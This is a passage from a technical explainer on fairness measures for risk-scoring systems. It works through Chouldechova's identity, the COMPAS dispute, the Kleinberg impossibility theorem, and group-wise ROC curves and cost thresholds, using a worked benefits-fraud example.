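The same reasoning works for people whom the system does not flag, with 1 − TPR and 1 − FPR in place of TPR and FPR:

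FOR / (1 − FOR) = p / (1 − p) × (1 − TPR) / (1 − FPR)

With equal TPR and FPR, the FOR would be 34% in group A and 18% in group B. Equalising the error rates would therefore widen the PPV gap from 4 to 16 percentage points and the FOR gap from 2 to 16.

### Chouldechova's identity

Solving the odds formula for FPR gives the equation at the centre of Chouldechova's paper:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

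The conversion from error rates to posterior probabilities follows from counting people in the four cells of the table of outcomes, so it holds for any rule that flags at least one positive case. It applies whether a model or an official makes the decisions, and whether or not the scores are calibrated.

Suppose the office wanted a PPV of 66% and a TPR of 55% in both groups. Group B already has these figures, with an FPR of 12.1%. In group A the prior odds are 1, so the FPR would have to be (0.34 / 0.66) × 0.55, or 28.3%. If the office instead matched group A's PPV and FPR to group B's, at 66% and 12.1%, group A's TPR would have to fall to 23.6%, and more than three quarters of its fraudsters would not be flagged.

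When two groups have the same PPV and TPR, the ratio of their FPRs equals the ratio of their prior odds. Here that ratio is 1 / 0.43, or 2.33, so honest claimants in group A would be 2.33 times as likely to face an investigation. Neither moving the threshold nor using a more accurate model can remove this difference, unless the model makes no false positives. In that case PPV is 100% and FPR is zero in both groups, and the TPRs can match at any level. Prediction is perfect only if TPR is also 100%.

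### The COMPAS dispute

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica journalists obtained the COMPAS scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and looked up their later criminal records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, excluding traffic tickets and some minor ordinance violations.

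COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica combined medium and high into "higher risk" because, according to Northpointe's user guide, supervision agencies take more interest in both than in low scores. It then counted outcomes for the defendants with two years of follow-up, of whom 3,696 were black and 2,454 were white.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
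|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| TPR | 72% | 52% |
| FPR | 45% | 23% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |
| FOR | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, which started the dispute on 23 May 2016, relied on the TPR and FPR. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants higher-risk. Among those who reoffended, it rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants low-risk.

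Northpointe's reply relied on PPV. Among defendants rated higher-risk, 37% of black defendants and 41% of white defendants did not reoffend, so the rating was about equally reliable for both groups. The company said ProPublica's error rates were of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency", because nobody knows at the time of the decision who will reoffend. It called the difference in error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups whose scores are distributed differently.

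The odds form shows how both could be right. For black defendants, the prior odds of rearrest were 1.06 and the likelihood ratio was 1.61, giving posterior odds of 1.70 and a PPV of 63%. For white defendants, the figures were 0.65 and 2.23, giving posterior odds of 1.45 and a PPV of 59%. The higher-risk label was weaker evidence of rearrest for black defendants, but their higher rate of rearrest offset this.

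Chouldechova's identity also shows how much of the gap in FPR came from the base rates. The FPR for black defendants was 1.91 times the FPR for white defendants, and this ratio is the product of three others: 1.63 for the prior odds, 0.85 for the odds of a false alarm among people rated higher-risk, and 1.38 for the TPR. If PPV and TPR had been equal across the two groups, the difference in base rates alone would have made the FPR 63% higher for black defendants. The fact that it was nearly twice as high also depended on how each group's scores were spread around the cut-off.

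Northpointe objected that the cut-off was too low. When ProPublica counted only high scores, the FPRs were 16% and 5%, so the gap narrowed in percentage points but the ratio rose to about three. Chouldechova found unequal error rates at every cut-off. COMPAS was still approximately calibrated, and its PPVs were about equal when scores above 4, or above any higher cut-off, counted as high-risk.

ProPublica made two mistakes when it defended its findings. Its *Technical Response to Northpointe* inferred from the likelihood ratios that, among defendants with higher scores, white defendants were more likely to reoffend than black defendants. The PPVs show the opposite, at 59% for white defendants and 63% for black defendants. A likelihood ratio measures how much a flag changes the odds of reoffending, but the resulting odds also depend on the prior odds. In a separate reply for general readers,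 ProPublica described the 45% for black defendants and 23% for white defendants as shares of those rated higher-risk, when they are shares of those who did not reoffend. The shares of those rated higher-risk who did not reoffend are Northpointe's figures, which are lower for black defendants (37%) than for white defendants (41%).

PPV depends strongly on the base rate. In ProPublica's figures for violent crime, the likelihood ratio for black defendants was 1.62, almost the same as for crime in general. But only 14% of them were arrested for a violent offence within two years, so the PPV was 21%, compared with 63% for crime in general.

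A mistake in ProPublica's data had a similar effect. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the dataset put the share of defendants who reoffended at 45.1%, when it should have been 36.2%. Correcting this has little effect on the FPR and false negative rate, but it lowers PPV. If the overall likelihood ratio stayed at 1.94, PPV would fall from 61% to about 52%. The two sides' measures would still conflict as long as the corrected base rates differed between the groups.

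The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from a defendant's. Arithmetic can't settle which perspective should count, because that is a moral question.

### The impossibility theorem for scores

Chouldechova's identity applies after someone has chosen a threshold. One might hope to avoid the conflict by giving officials the scores and setting no threshold at all. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that this doesn't work either. They considered three conditions on a score:

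- Calibration within groups, as in the fraud check.
- Balance for the positive class, which means that positive cases have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class, which means that negative cases have the same average score in both groups.

The balance conditions extend equal TPR and equal FPR to scores. The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

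The proof is short. Let x be the average score of a group's negative cases and y the average score of its positive cases. If the score is calibrated, a fraction s of the people who score s are positive cases, so their scores add up to the number of positive cases among them. Adding up over every value of the score, the group's total score equals its number of positive cases. Dividing by the size of the group gives

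(1 − p) × x + p × y = p

which rearranges to

(1 − p) × x = p × (1 − y)

Under the two balance conditions, x and y are the same in both groups. If y is less than 1, the prior odds equal x / (1 − y), so the two groups must have the same prior odds and therefore the same base rate. If the base rates differ, y must be 1, and then x must be 0. Every positive case then has a score of 1 and every negative case a score of 0, which is perfect prediction.

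In the fraud check, honest claimants have an average score of 0.34 in group A and 0.22 in group B, while fraudsters average 0.66 in group A and 0.49 in group B. On average, an honest member of group A therefore looks riskier than an honest member of group B before anyone sets a threshold. If x is the average score of honest claimants and y is the average score of fraudsters, the ratio x / (1 − y) is 1 in group A and 0.43 in group B, which equals each group's prior odds.

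Equal base rates make the three conditions compatible, but they do not ensure that a given score meets them. A score that gives everyone the common base rate meets all three but cannot tell people apart. A more informative score fails both balance conditions, even with equal base rates, if it separates positive from negative cases better in one group than in the other.

The theorem makes no assumption about where the scores come from, so it applies to human judgement as well as to software, and to models that use group membership. It also covers yes-or-no decisions, which can be treated as scores by assigning the PPV to each flagged person and the FOR to everyone else. Therefore, if base rates differ between groups and prediction is imperfect, a classifier cannot have equal PPV and equal FOR across groups and also satisfy equalised odds.

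### Which measures can still match

Many pairs of measures remain compatible. Suppose the office leaves its decisions for group B alone, with 25% flagged, a TPR of 55%, an FPR of 12.1%, a PPV of 66% and a FOR of 18%. To match it on a given pair, group A would need these figures:

| Matched pair | Share flagged | TPR | FPR | PPV | FOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR and FPR | 34% | 55% | 12.1% | 82% | 34% |
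| PPV and FOR | 67% | 88% | 45.3% | 66% | 18% |
| PPV and TPR | 42% | 55% | 28.3% | 66% | 39% |
| PPV and FPR | 18% | 23.6% | 12.1% | 66% | 47% |
| PPV and share flagged | 25% | 33% | 17% | 66% | 45% |

The office could reach the figures in the top two rows by making full use of its existing scores. To match the other three rows, it would have to flag some low-scoring members of group A while not flagging people with higher scores, because its scores can achieve a PPV above 66% at those rates.

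Adding the share flagged to either of the top two rows creates another impossible set. A group's share flagged equals FPR + p × (TPR − FPR). If TPR and FPR are equal across groups, the shares flagged can be equal only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR, in which case a flag carries no information. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) examines this extra precondition from both directions. A group's base rate is also the average of its PPV and FOR, weighted by the shares flagged and not flagged. If PPV, FOR and the share flagged all match across groups, the base rates must match too.

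When groups have different base rates, a calibrated score can satisfy balance for one class but not for both. The groups' average scores must also differ, because the average of a calibrated score within a group is that group's base rate.

Another approach is to require calibration of the score and equal error rates of the decisions based on it. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes work by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, who take this approach and work out when suitable scores exist. Their result doesn't contradict the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, because the scores still fail a balance condition. The decisions also still have unequal positive predictive values or false omission rates.

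All these results assume fixed base rates, although people may change their behaviour in response to a rule. The same paper describes a model by Jung and colleagues in which people decide whether to comply with the law based partly on how the system will classify them. If the evidence about compliers has the same distribution in every group, and so does the evidence about offenders, the rule that minimises crime has equal error rates across groups. Preventing crime and equalising error rates then do not conflict, but PPV may still differ between groups.

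### Why calibrated scores give unequal PPVs

The fraud check's scores are calibrated, but its PPV is 70% for group A and 66% for group B because more of group B's flagged claimants have scores near the threshold. The odds form of Bayes' rule shows how this affects the strength of a flag as evidence.

At any single score, the difference in likelihood ratios between the groups exactly offsets the difference in base rates. In group A, 20% of fraudsters and 20% of honest claimants have a score of 0.5, so the likelihood ratio of that score is 1. In group B, the shares are 16.7% and 7.1%, so the ratio is 2.33. Multiplying each ratio by the group's prior odds gives posterior odds of 1 in both groups. At each of the other four scores, the likelihood ratio is also 2.33 times as high in group B as in group A.

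For a flag, which combines several scores, the likelihood ratio is 1.94 times as high in group B, which is not quite enough to offset the difference in base rates.

The gap between the PPVs depends on the threshold. If the office flagged everyone, the PPVs would be the base rates, 50% and 30%. At a threshold of 0.3 they are 60% and 46%, and at 0.7 they are 80% and 77%. At 0.9, where only one score remains above the threshold, both are 90%. This helps explain why COMPAS had about equal PPVs at higher cut-offs but not at the lowest ones. Chouldechova notes that a score with only two values avoids the problem, because everyone flagged then has the same score.

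Imperfect calibration adds a further gap. Benger and Ligett developed a method for equalising PPV and FOR, and proved that if the scores are off by at most some amount, the gaps in PPV and FOR are each at most twice that amount. If scores are off by up to 3 points, for example, a rule designed for equal PPVs could leave a gap of up to 6 points. The gaps in their experiments were considerably smaller than the proven limit.

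### Weaker conditions and longer lists

Someone who wants to keep the balance conditions might replace calibration with a less demanding condition. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) examines one candidate, base rate tracking, which requires the difference between a group's average score and its base rate to be the same in every group. For example, scores that average 10 points above the base rate in both groups meet this condition, even though they overstate risk in both. Calibrated scores always meet it because the difference is zero in every group.

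Stewart and colleagues proved that base rate tracking conflicts with the two balance conditions in the same way as calibration. With x and y defined as before, a group's average score minus its base rate is

x − p × (x + 1 − y)

If x, y and this difference are all the same in both groups, then p × (x + 1 − y) is also the same. So either the base rates are equal, or x + 1 − y is zero, which happens only when x is 0 and y is 1. They also proved the same result for ratios of average scores to base rates.

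The extension matters because one can read calibration as partly a demand for accuracy, so the original theorem might show only that equal treatment conflicts with accuracy. Base rate tracking requires only that any overstatement of risk be the same for each group. It therefore allows inaccurate scores, but it still conflicts with equal treatment.

ProPublica made a similar comparison using flags instead of scores. COMPAS rated 59% of black defendants higher-risk, and 51% of black defendants reoffended. For white defendants, the figures were 35% and 39%. ProPublica took this to mean that the tool overestimated risk for black defendants and underestimated it for white defendants. But a threshold can produce this pattern even when the scores don't exaggerate anyone's risk. The fraud check flags 60% of group A, where the base rate is 50%, and 25% of group B, where it is 30%, yet its scores are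 perfectly calibrated and their average in each group equals the base rate.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that no finite list of fairness criteria, however long, can rule out every difference in treatment. In its framework, a fairness criterion compares the average of some function of people's recorded features in two groups. Selection-rate parity, for example, uses a function that is 1 for people the system flags and 0 for everyone else. Each criterion checks the difference between the groups in one direction, and there are infinitely many directions. If the groups' features are distributed differently at all, some criterion outside the list fails, even when the base rates are equal.

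This result is less damaging to audits than it may seem, because the criterion that fails could be a comparison that nobody has a moral reason to care about. Smola and Smola also acknowledge that a finite list is enough for a limited class of criteria, such as all weighted sums of a fixed set of features. On the COMPAS data, once they had satisfied the two most informative criteria, the remaining difference was too small to measure.

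They also derived the older impossibility results from longer lists of requirements. Requiring equal selection rates at every possible threshold means the scores must have the same distribution in both groups. Requiring equal error rates at every threshold means the two groups' positive cases must have the same score distribution, and so must their negative cases. A third requirement, the looser definition of calibration, is that each score correspond to the same risk in both groups. When base rates differ, any two of these requirements together leave only a perfect score, a useless score or no score at all. Smola and Smola note that researchers studying educational and employment tests found in the 1960s and 1970s that their definitions of fairness could not all hold at once.

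### How severe the conflict is

Exact equality is a demanding standard that few organisations need. The table below keeps group B's figures fixed and varies group A's base rate. One column gives the FPR that group A would have if its PPV and TPR matched group B's. The other gives the PPV that group A would have if its TPR and FPR matched group B's.

| Base rate in A | Base rate in B | FPR in A (12.1% in B) | PPV in A (66% in B) |
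|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 30% | 13.3% | 68% |
| 35% | 30% | 15.3% | 71% |
| 40% | 30% | 18.9% | 75% |
| 50% | 30% | 28.3% | 82% |

The unavoidable gap is smaller than the sampling error in most audits when base rates differ by two points, but it is hard to ignore when they differ by 20. Kleinberg and colleagues proved more generally that a score can nearly meet all three of their conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. They did not define "nearly" with tolerances that a practitioner could use.

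In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) searched a grid of values of FPR, false negative rate and PPV for two groups. They counted the combinations that satisfied Chouldechova's identity while keeping the gap between the groups on each measure within a tolerance. With no tolerance, combinations existed only where the base rates were equal. With a tolerance of 5 points, there were many combinations as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points. There were more when PPV was higher and when the base rates were close to 50%, so groups with base rates of 40% and 50% had more combinations than groups with 10% and 20%.

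They then looked for acceptable decisions in five real datasets, including exam results, loans and health records. For each dataset they asked whether any list of k people would meet the tolerances. The results varied:

| Outcome and groups | Base rates | List sizes that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, women and men | 44% and 49% | All |
| Ukrainian mathematics exam, rural and urban pupils | 40% and 28% | 5% to 90% of people |
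| Diabetes risk, women and men | 90% and 45% | 5% to 10% of people |
| Ukrainian language exam, girls and boys | 4% and 11% | None |
| German exam, rural and urban pupils | 27% and 9% | None |

The difference in base rates did not by itself determine whether a list worked. No list worked for the language exam, where the difference was only 6 points, while some short lists worked for diabetes, where it was 45 points.

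Bell and colleagues show that suitable lists often exist, but not that anyone could have produced them. Their program selected people using the true outcomes, whereas a real model has to select them before the outcomes are known. The share of the grid that satisfies the tolerances doesn't show that a model could produce such lists either, since those combinations may be unreachable with the information available to it.

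Success also depends on which gaps count and how an auditor measures them. Suppose the benefits office flagged all 50 members of group B with a score of 0.9, and a random 83 of the 200 members of group A with that score. TPR would be 15% in both groups, so the office would miss 85% of the fraud. PPV would be 90% in both groups, and FPR would be 1.7% in group A and 0.7% in group B. No gap would exceed 1 percentage point, but an honest claimant in group A would still be 2.33 times as likely to face an investigation as one in group B.

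If a court using COMPAS ignored a random third of the higher-risk ratings given to black defendants, the gaps between black and white defendants would be about 4 points in TPR, 6 in FPR and 4 in PPV. But 44% of the black defendants treated as low-risk would reoffend, compared with 29% of the white defendants. That is a 15-point gap in FOR, which Bell and colleagues did not try to match when they matched the other three measures.

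*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) argues that impossibility results often overstate the trade-offs in practice, and that small tolerances leave many approximately fair models available. Bell and colleagues also cite work by Rodolfa and colleagues on four public policy problems, where equalising false negative rates barely reduced PPV. The impossibility theorems do not apply to that result, however, because it concerns overall PPV and did not require PPV to be equal across groups.

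Smola and Smola provide a lower limit on the gaps for a different combination, selection-rate parity with equalised odds. The gap in the share flagged plus the larger of the gaps in TPR and FPR must be at least the difference between TPR and FPR in either group, multiplied by the difference in base rates. In the fraud check, group A's TPR exceeds its FPR by 48 points and the base rates differ by 20 points, so the gaps must total at least 9.6 points. They currently total 64 points, 35 in the share flagged and 29 in TPR. If the office gave group A the same TPR and FPR as group B, the total would be 8.6 points, all in the share flagged. This is the smallest possible total for a system whose TPR exceeds its FPR by 43 points.

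## Reading fairness measures off each group's ROC curve

A plot with one ROC curve for each group shows conflicts between fairness measures as lines that do not meet where the office needs them to. The plot also helps to explain a gap in error rates, which may arise because the score is less informative about one group or because the same threshold falls at a different point on each group's curve.

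### Drawing one curve per group

Each group's ROC curve runs from the bottom-left corner, where the system flags nobody, to the top-right corner, where it flags everyone. For the fraud check, the points are as follows, written as (FPR, TPR) in per cent:

| Threshold | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | (4, 36) | (0.7, 15) |
| 0.7 | (16, 64) | (5, 38.3) |
| 0.5 | (36, 84) | (12.1, 55) |
| 0.3 | (64, 96) | (42.1, 85) |
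| 0.1 | (100, 100) | (100, 100) |

Straight lines between the points complete each curve. The office could operate anywhere on these lines by flagging everyone above a certain score and a random share of the people with exactly that score. González-Pérez, Stensrud and Piccininni (2026) draw the curve this way for medical tests with few possible scores in *On the Choice of Using Raw or Demographically-Corrected Scores*.

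The ROC curve shows the highest TPR the office can achieve at each FPR with its scores. A rule below the curve catches fewer fraudsters than the office could catch at the same FPR. On the diagonal from (0,0) to (1,1), TPR equals FPR, so a flag carries no information about whether someone is a fraudster. The office can also reach points below the diagonal. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) describes the lower boundary of the reachable region as the ROC curve of the same score reversed.

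### Finding each measure on the plot

Equal TPR means the groups' points are at the same height, and equal FPR means they are on the same vertical line. Equalised odds requires both, so the groups must share a single point. These three criteria don't depend on the base rates, but the other measures do.

For PPV, Bayes' rule in odds form rearranges to

TPR / FPR = PPV / (1 − PPV) × (1 − p) / p

The left side is the slope of a straight line from the bottom-left corner to the group's point. For a given PPV, all of a group's possible points lie on one ray from that corner, and groups with different base rates have different rays. For a PPV of 70%, the slope is 2.33 in group A and 5.44 in group B. Group A is on its ray at a threshold of 0.5, since 84 / 36 is 2.33. Group B's ray meets its curve at (8.6, 46.7), halfway between the points for thresholds of 0.7 and 0.5. To reach that point, the office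 would flag all 150 people in group B who score 0.7 or more and half of the 100 who score 0.5. Of these 200 people, 140 committed fraud.

Two different rays from the same corner meet only at that corner, so groups on different rays cannot have both equal PPV and equalised odds anywhere else on the plot. At a PPV of 100%, both rays lie along the left edge, so there is no conflict.

FOR works the same way from the opposite corner:

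(1 − TPR) / (1 − FPR) = FOR / (1 − FOR) × (1 − p) / p

This is the slope of the line from the group's point to the top-right corner. For a FOR of 20%, the slope is 0.25 in group A and 0.58 in group B. At (8.6, 46.7), 160 of the 800 people the office would not flag in group B are fraudsters, so group B's line also meets its curve there. At that point, group B would match both the PPV and FOR that group A has at a threshold of 0.5, but its TPR would be 46.7%, against 84% in group A, and its FPR would be 8.6%, against 36%. With a less informative score, the two lines could cross above group B's curve, in which case the office could not match both measures.

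The share flagged, q, is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, which rearranges to

TPR = q / p − (1 − p) / p × FPR

This line has a slope of −1 in group A and −2.33 in group B. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* proves that the two groups' lines always cross on the diagonal, where TPR and FPR both equal q, which is why selection-rate parity conflicts with equalised odds. That paper uses "posterior probability" to mean the share flagged, not PPV. If the office flagged 25% of each group, group B would stay at (12.1, 55) and the best point for group A would be (7, 43).

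An auditor who knows only the share of a group that is flagged knows which line the group is on, but not where on that line. In the paper's invented example, a bank preselects 30% of mortgage applicants in each of two groups, and a positive case is someone who would repay. The base rates are 33% for experienced workers and 10% for young workers. The bank selects 70% of those who would repay in both groups. Among those who would not repay, it selects 10% of the experienced workers and 25.6% of the young workers. An auditor who compared only the shares selected would miss this difference. The paper warns that studies often rely on these shares because the true outcomes are unknown, and cites an investigation of student grants in the Netherlands.

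If PPV and the share flagged are both fixed, each group again has only one possible point. Its TPR is q × PPV / p, so the groups' TPRs are inversely proportional to their base rates, as Garg and colleagues show. With 25% flagged and a PPV of 66%, group A's point is (17, 33), far below its curve, which has a TPR of 65% at that FPR.

### Lines of equal cost

The plot can also show how harmful the errors are in total. If a false positive costs c_FP and a false negative costs c_FN, the average cost of errors per person in a group is

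c_FP × (1 − p) × FPR + c_FN × p × (1 − TPR)

Points with the same cost lie on a line with slope c_FP / c_FN × (1 − p) / p, which *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* calls an iso-performance line. Lines closer to the top-left corner have lower costs. When both errors cost the same, the slope is (1 − p) / p and, as Charpentier (2022) notes in *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models*, all points on the line have the same accuracy.

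Suppose that the office rates the harm of a wrongful investigation at 2 and that of a missed fraud at 3. The slopes of all the lines are then:

| Equal across groups | Where each group lies | Slope in A | Slope in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV of 70% | A ray from the bottom-left corner | 2.33 | 5.44 |
| FOR of 20% | A line through the top-right corner | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Share flagged | A falling line | −1 | −2.33 |
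| Cost of errors per person | A rising line | 0.67 | 1.56 |

Every line is 2.33 times as steep in group B because every formula contains the factor (1 − p) / p, which is 1 in group A and 2.33 in group B.

The same lines can set limits on FPR. *Partial VOROS* (Ratigan, Heuton and colleagues, 2025) studies hospital alerts that warn staff when a patient may be deteriorating. Staff learn to ignore alerts that are usually wrong. In a survey it cites of critical care doctors in South Korea, the median doctor wanted a PPV of at least 28.5%. If 10% of patients are positive cases, as in some of the paper's data, TPR must be at least 3.6 times FPR to reach that PPV. An alert that finds 80% of deteriorating patients can then have an FPR of at most 22%. If staff can respond to alerts for only 20% of patients, the limit on FPR falls to 13%.

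The same limit can be stricter for one group than for another. If the benefits office required a PPV of at least 60%, the ray's slope would be 1.5 in group A and 3.5 in group B. A threshold of 0.3 just meets this requirement in group A, where TPR / FPR is 96 / 64, or 1.5, but fails it in group B, where the ratio is 2.

### How the gaps change with the threshold

The table below gives each rate in group A minus the same rate in group B, in percentage points.

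| Threshold | TPR | FPR | PPV | FOR | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 21 | 3.3 | 0 | 13.2 | 15 |
| 0.7 | 25.7 | 11 | 3.3 | 8.2 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 29 | 23.9 | 4 | 2 | 35 |
| 0.3 | 11 | 21.9 | 13.6 | 0 | 25 |

No threshold in the table closes more than one gap. The groups have equal PPV only at 0.9 and equal FOR only at 0.3, where everyone the office does not flag has the same score. As the threshold falls, the PPV gap grows and the FOR gap shrinks.

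Ratios give a different impression from differences. At a threshold of 0.9, the FPR gap is only 3.3 points, but an honest claimant in group A is 5.6 times as likely to face an investigation as one in group B. At 0.3, the gap is 21.9 points and the ratio is 1.5. An office could therefore describe the strictest threshold as the fairest to honest claimants if it used the difference, or the least fair if it used the ratio. The ratio for missed fraudsters changes in the opposite direction. Fraudsters in group B are 1.3 times as likely as those in group A to escape a flag at 0.9, and 3.75 times as likely at 0.3.

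### Why one threshold lands at different places

When the office lowers its threshold to include people with a score of t, suppose that it newly flags n people in a group of N. If the score is calibrated, t × n of them are positive cases and (1 − t) × n are negative cases. The group has p × N positive cases in all, so TPR rises by t × n / (p × N). Similarly, FPR rises by (1 − t) × n / ((1 − p) × N). Dividing the rise in TPR by the rise in FPR gives the slope of the curve at that score:

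slope = t / (1 − t) × (1 − p) / p

The number of people with the score cancels out, and only the score and the base rate remain.

| Score | Slope in A | Slope in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 21 |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 5.44 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.26 |

Each curve starts steeply in the bottom-left corner, where the system flags nobody, and flattens as the threshold falls. At any given score, group B's curve is 2.33 times as steep as group A's, so a shared threshold puts group B on a steeper part of its curve, nearer that corner. The system therefore flags members of group B less readily, even though it applies the same rule to everyone. To reach the slope that group A's curve has at a threshold of 0.5, the office would have to lower group B's threshold to 0.3.

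The slope always equals the score's likelihood ratio, so the formula can be adapted to scores that are not probabilities, such as COMPAS's. González-Pérez and colleagues note that the slope falls steadily only if a higher score is always stronger evidence. If part of a curve gets steeper from left to right, some people with lower scores are riskier than people with higher ones, so a simple threshold is the wrong way to use the score.

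Hardt and colleagues distinguish "identical" curves, on which every threshold gives both groups the same point, from "matching" curves, which have the same shape but on which a threshold can give the groups different points. In their example, the base rates are 88% and 12%. Positive cases have the same distribution of evidence in both groups, as do negative cases. The most accurate score also uses group membership, which is informative because the base rates differ. The two curves match, with an area of 0.92 under each. But a threshold of one half gives the group with the higher base rate a false positive rate of 50% and a true positive rate of 97.7%, while the other group's rates are 2.3% and 50%.

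Changing the scores within a group can move its point along its ROC curve without changing the curve. Doctors often correct the results of cognitive tests by comparing each person with unimpaired people of the same age or education. González-Pérez and colleagues prove that such a correction changes only which point on each group's curve a given cut-off produces. A good correction gives every group the same FPR, but it does not guarantee equal TPRs.

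It can also lower the TPR for the population as a whole. The researchers tested this on 1,317 people who had taken the Mini-Mental State Examination, a common dementia screening test on which a low score suggests impairment. With the overall FPR held equal, uncorrected scores detected more impaired people than age-corrected scores at cut-offs of 28 and 29 points. At 25 to 27 points, where the overall FPR was 10% or less, the result was inconclusive. In an analysis that assumed normally distributed scores, the uncorrected scores detected more impaired people at every FPR.

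### The threshold with the lowest cost

The cheapest point on a curve is where the lowest-cost line that still reaches the curve just touches it. *The VOROS* (2024) proves that a point has the lowest cost if the whole curve lies on or below the equal-cost line through it. On a smooth curve, the two slopes are equal at that point:

t / (1 − t) × (1 − p) / p = c_FP / c_FN × (1 − p) / p

The factor (1 − p) / p cancels, which leaves

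t = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

The same formula follows from considering one person at a time. If someone has a probability s of being a positive case, flagging them has an expected cost of (1 − s) × c_FP, and not flagging them has an expected cost of s × c_FN. Flagging has the lower expected cost when s exceeds the threshold above.

The base rate does not appear in the formula. If errors are equally costly in both groups and the scores are calibrated, the cheapest rule is therefore one threshold for everyone, even though it puts the groups at different points. With costs of 2 and 3, the best threshold is 0.4. No claimant scores between 0.3 and 0.5, so in practice this means flagging everyone with a score of 0.5 or more. The total costs confirm this:

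| Threshold | Cost in A | Cost in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 775 |
| 0.7 | 700 | 625 |
| 0.5 | 600 | 575 |
| 0.3 | 700 | 725 |

More than one point on a ROC curve can minimize the expected harm from errors. If both errors are equally harmful, thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 are equally good in both groups, because a claimant with a score of 0.5 is as likely to be honest as not.

The formula also works in reverse, so someone judging a threshold that others chose can work out how bad one error would have to be relative to the other to justify it. In the fraud check, a threshold of 0.5 does the least harm overall if a wrongful investigation is between 43% and 100% as bad as a missed fraud. For a threshold of 0.9 to do the least harm, a wrongful investigation would have to be between 2.33 and 9 times as bad.

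In their study of 301,536 American credit scores, Hardt and colleagues started from a cut-off of 620, which lenders commonly used for loans at the best rates. Of people with that score, 18% defaulted on some account within 18 to 24 months. If lending stops being profitable at 620, refusing someone who would repay must cost 18 for every 82 lost by lending to someone who would default. With default as the positive outcome, the formula gives a cut-off of 18 / (18 + 82), or 18%. The researchers count repayment as the positive outcome, so they state the same cut-off as 82%. A lender that wanted only profit would set each group's cut-off at the score where 18% default. That score would be the same for every group only if a given score meant the same risk in each.

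The formula counts only the costs of errors. If investigating a fraudster also costs money, c_FN should be the cost of missing the fraud minus the cost of catching it. In *The VOROS* and the later paper by Ratigan and colleagues, t is the share of the cost of all possible errors that comes from false positives, not a score. This share depends on the base rate, so with costs of 2 and 3, it is 0.4 in group A but 0.61 in group B.

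### Nested curves, crossing curves and equal areas

If one group's curve is above the other's at every FPR, the score separates positive from negative cases better in that group. Hardt and colleagues found that credit scores predicted repayment best for white borrowers, whose curve was above those of black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. They stress that a lower curve means the score predicts less accurately for that group, not that the group defaults more often. Changing the thresholds cannot raise a group's curve, so the remedy is better information about that group.

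When two groups' ROC curves cross, which curve is higher depends on the FPR at which the organisation operates. In the fraud check, group B's curve is higher at FPRs below 3.1% and group A's is higher above 12.1%. The crossing is weak evidence of a real difference because it depends on five honest claimants in group B with a score of 0.9. If group B's true FPR at that threshold were 1.7%, the upper end of its Wilson interval, group B's point would be almost exactly on group A's curve.

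The two curves coincide between FPRs of 5% and 12.1%, so group B's point at a threshold of 0.5, (12.1, 55), is also on group A's curve. The 29-point gap in TPR at that threshold arises entirely because the threshold puts group A further along its curve, not because the score is less informative about group B. The office could give both groups the same error rates by setting a higher threshold for group A, but not by using a single threshold.

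The areas under the curves, 0.82 in group A and 0.79 in group B, do not show this gap. Mitchell and colleagues list equal area as a fairness measure and liken it to equal accuracy. Groups can have equal areas but widely different error rates, as in the example from Hardt and colleagues, where the areas are equal and the TPRs are 97.7% and 50%.

Charpentier points out that curves with different shapes can also have the same area under them. For example, a score might identify half of one group's positive cases with certainty but be unable to separate anyone else, so its curve runs from (0, 50) to (100, 100). In another group, the score might clear half of the negative cases with certainty but be unable to separate the rest, so the curve runs from (0, 0) to (50, 100). Both areas are 0.75, but a police force that stopped no innocent people could still find half of the positive cases in the first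 group and none in the second.

Two papers therefore compare more than the area under each group's curve. *FROC* (2024) measures the distance between the groups' curves at each FPR and presents this as an extension of equalised odds to every threshold. That overstates what the measure shows when everyone faces the same threshold. If the curves match, the distance is zero even when that threshold gives the groups different true and false positive rates.

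*Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (2020) avoids this problem by comparing the groups' positive cases with each other, and then their negative cases. For the positive cases in the fraud check, this means plotting group B's TPR on the horizontal axis and group A's on the vertical axis at each threshold, which gives (15, 36), (38.3, 64), (55, 84) and (85, 96). If the groups had equal TPRs at every threshold, these points would be on the diagonal. Because equality everywhere is hard to achieve, the paper proposes requiring it only at a few points in the range that the organisation might use. A bank that wants a low FPR, for example, could ignore the thresholds that give a high one.

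### The direction of the gaps

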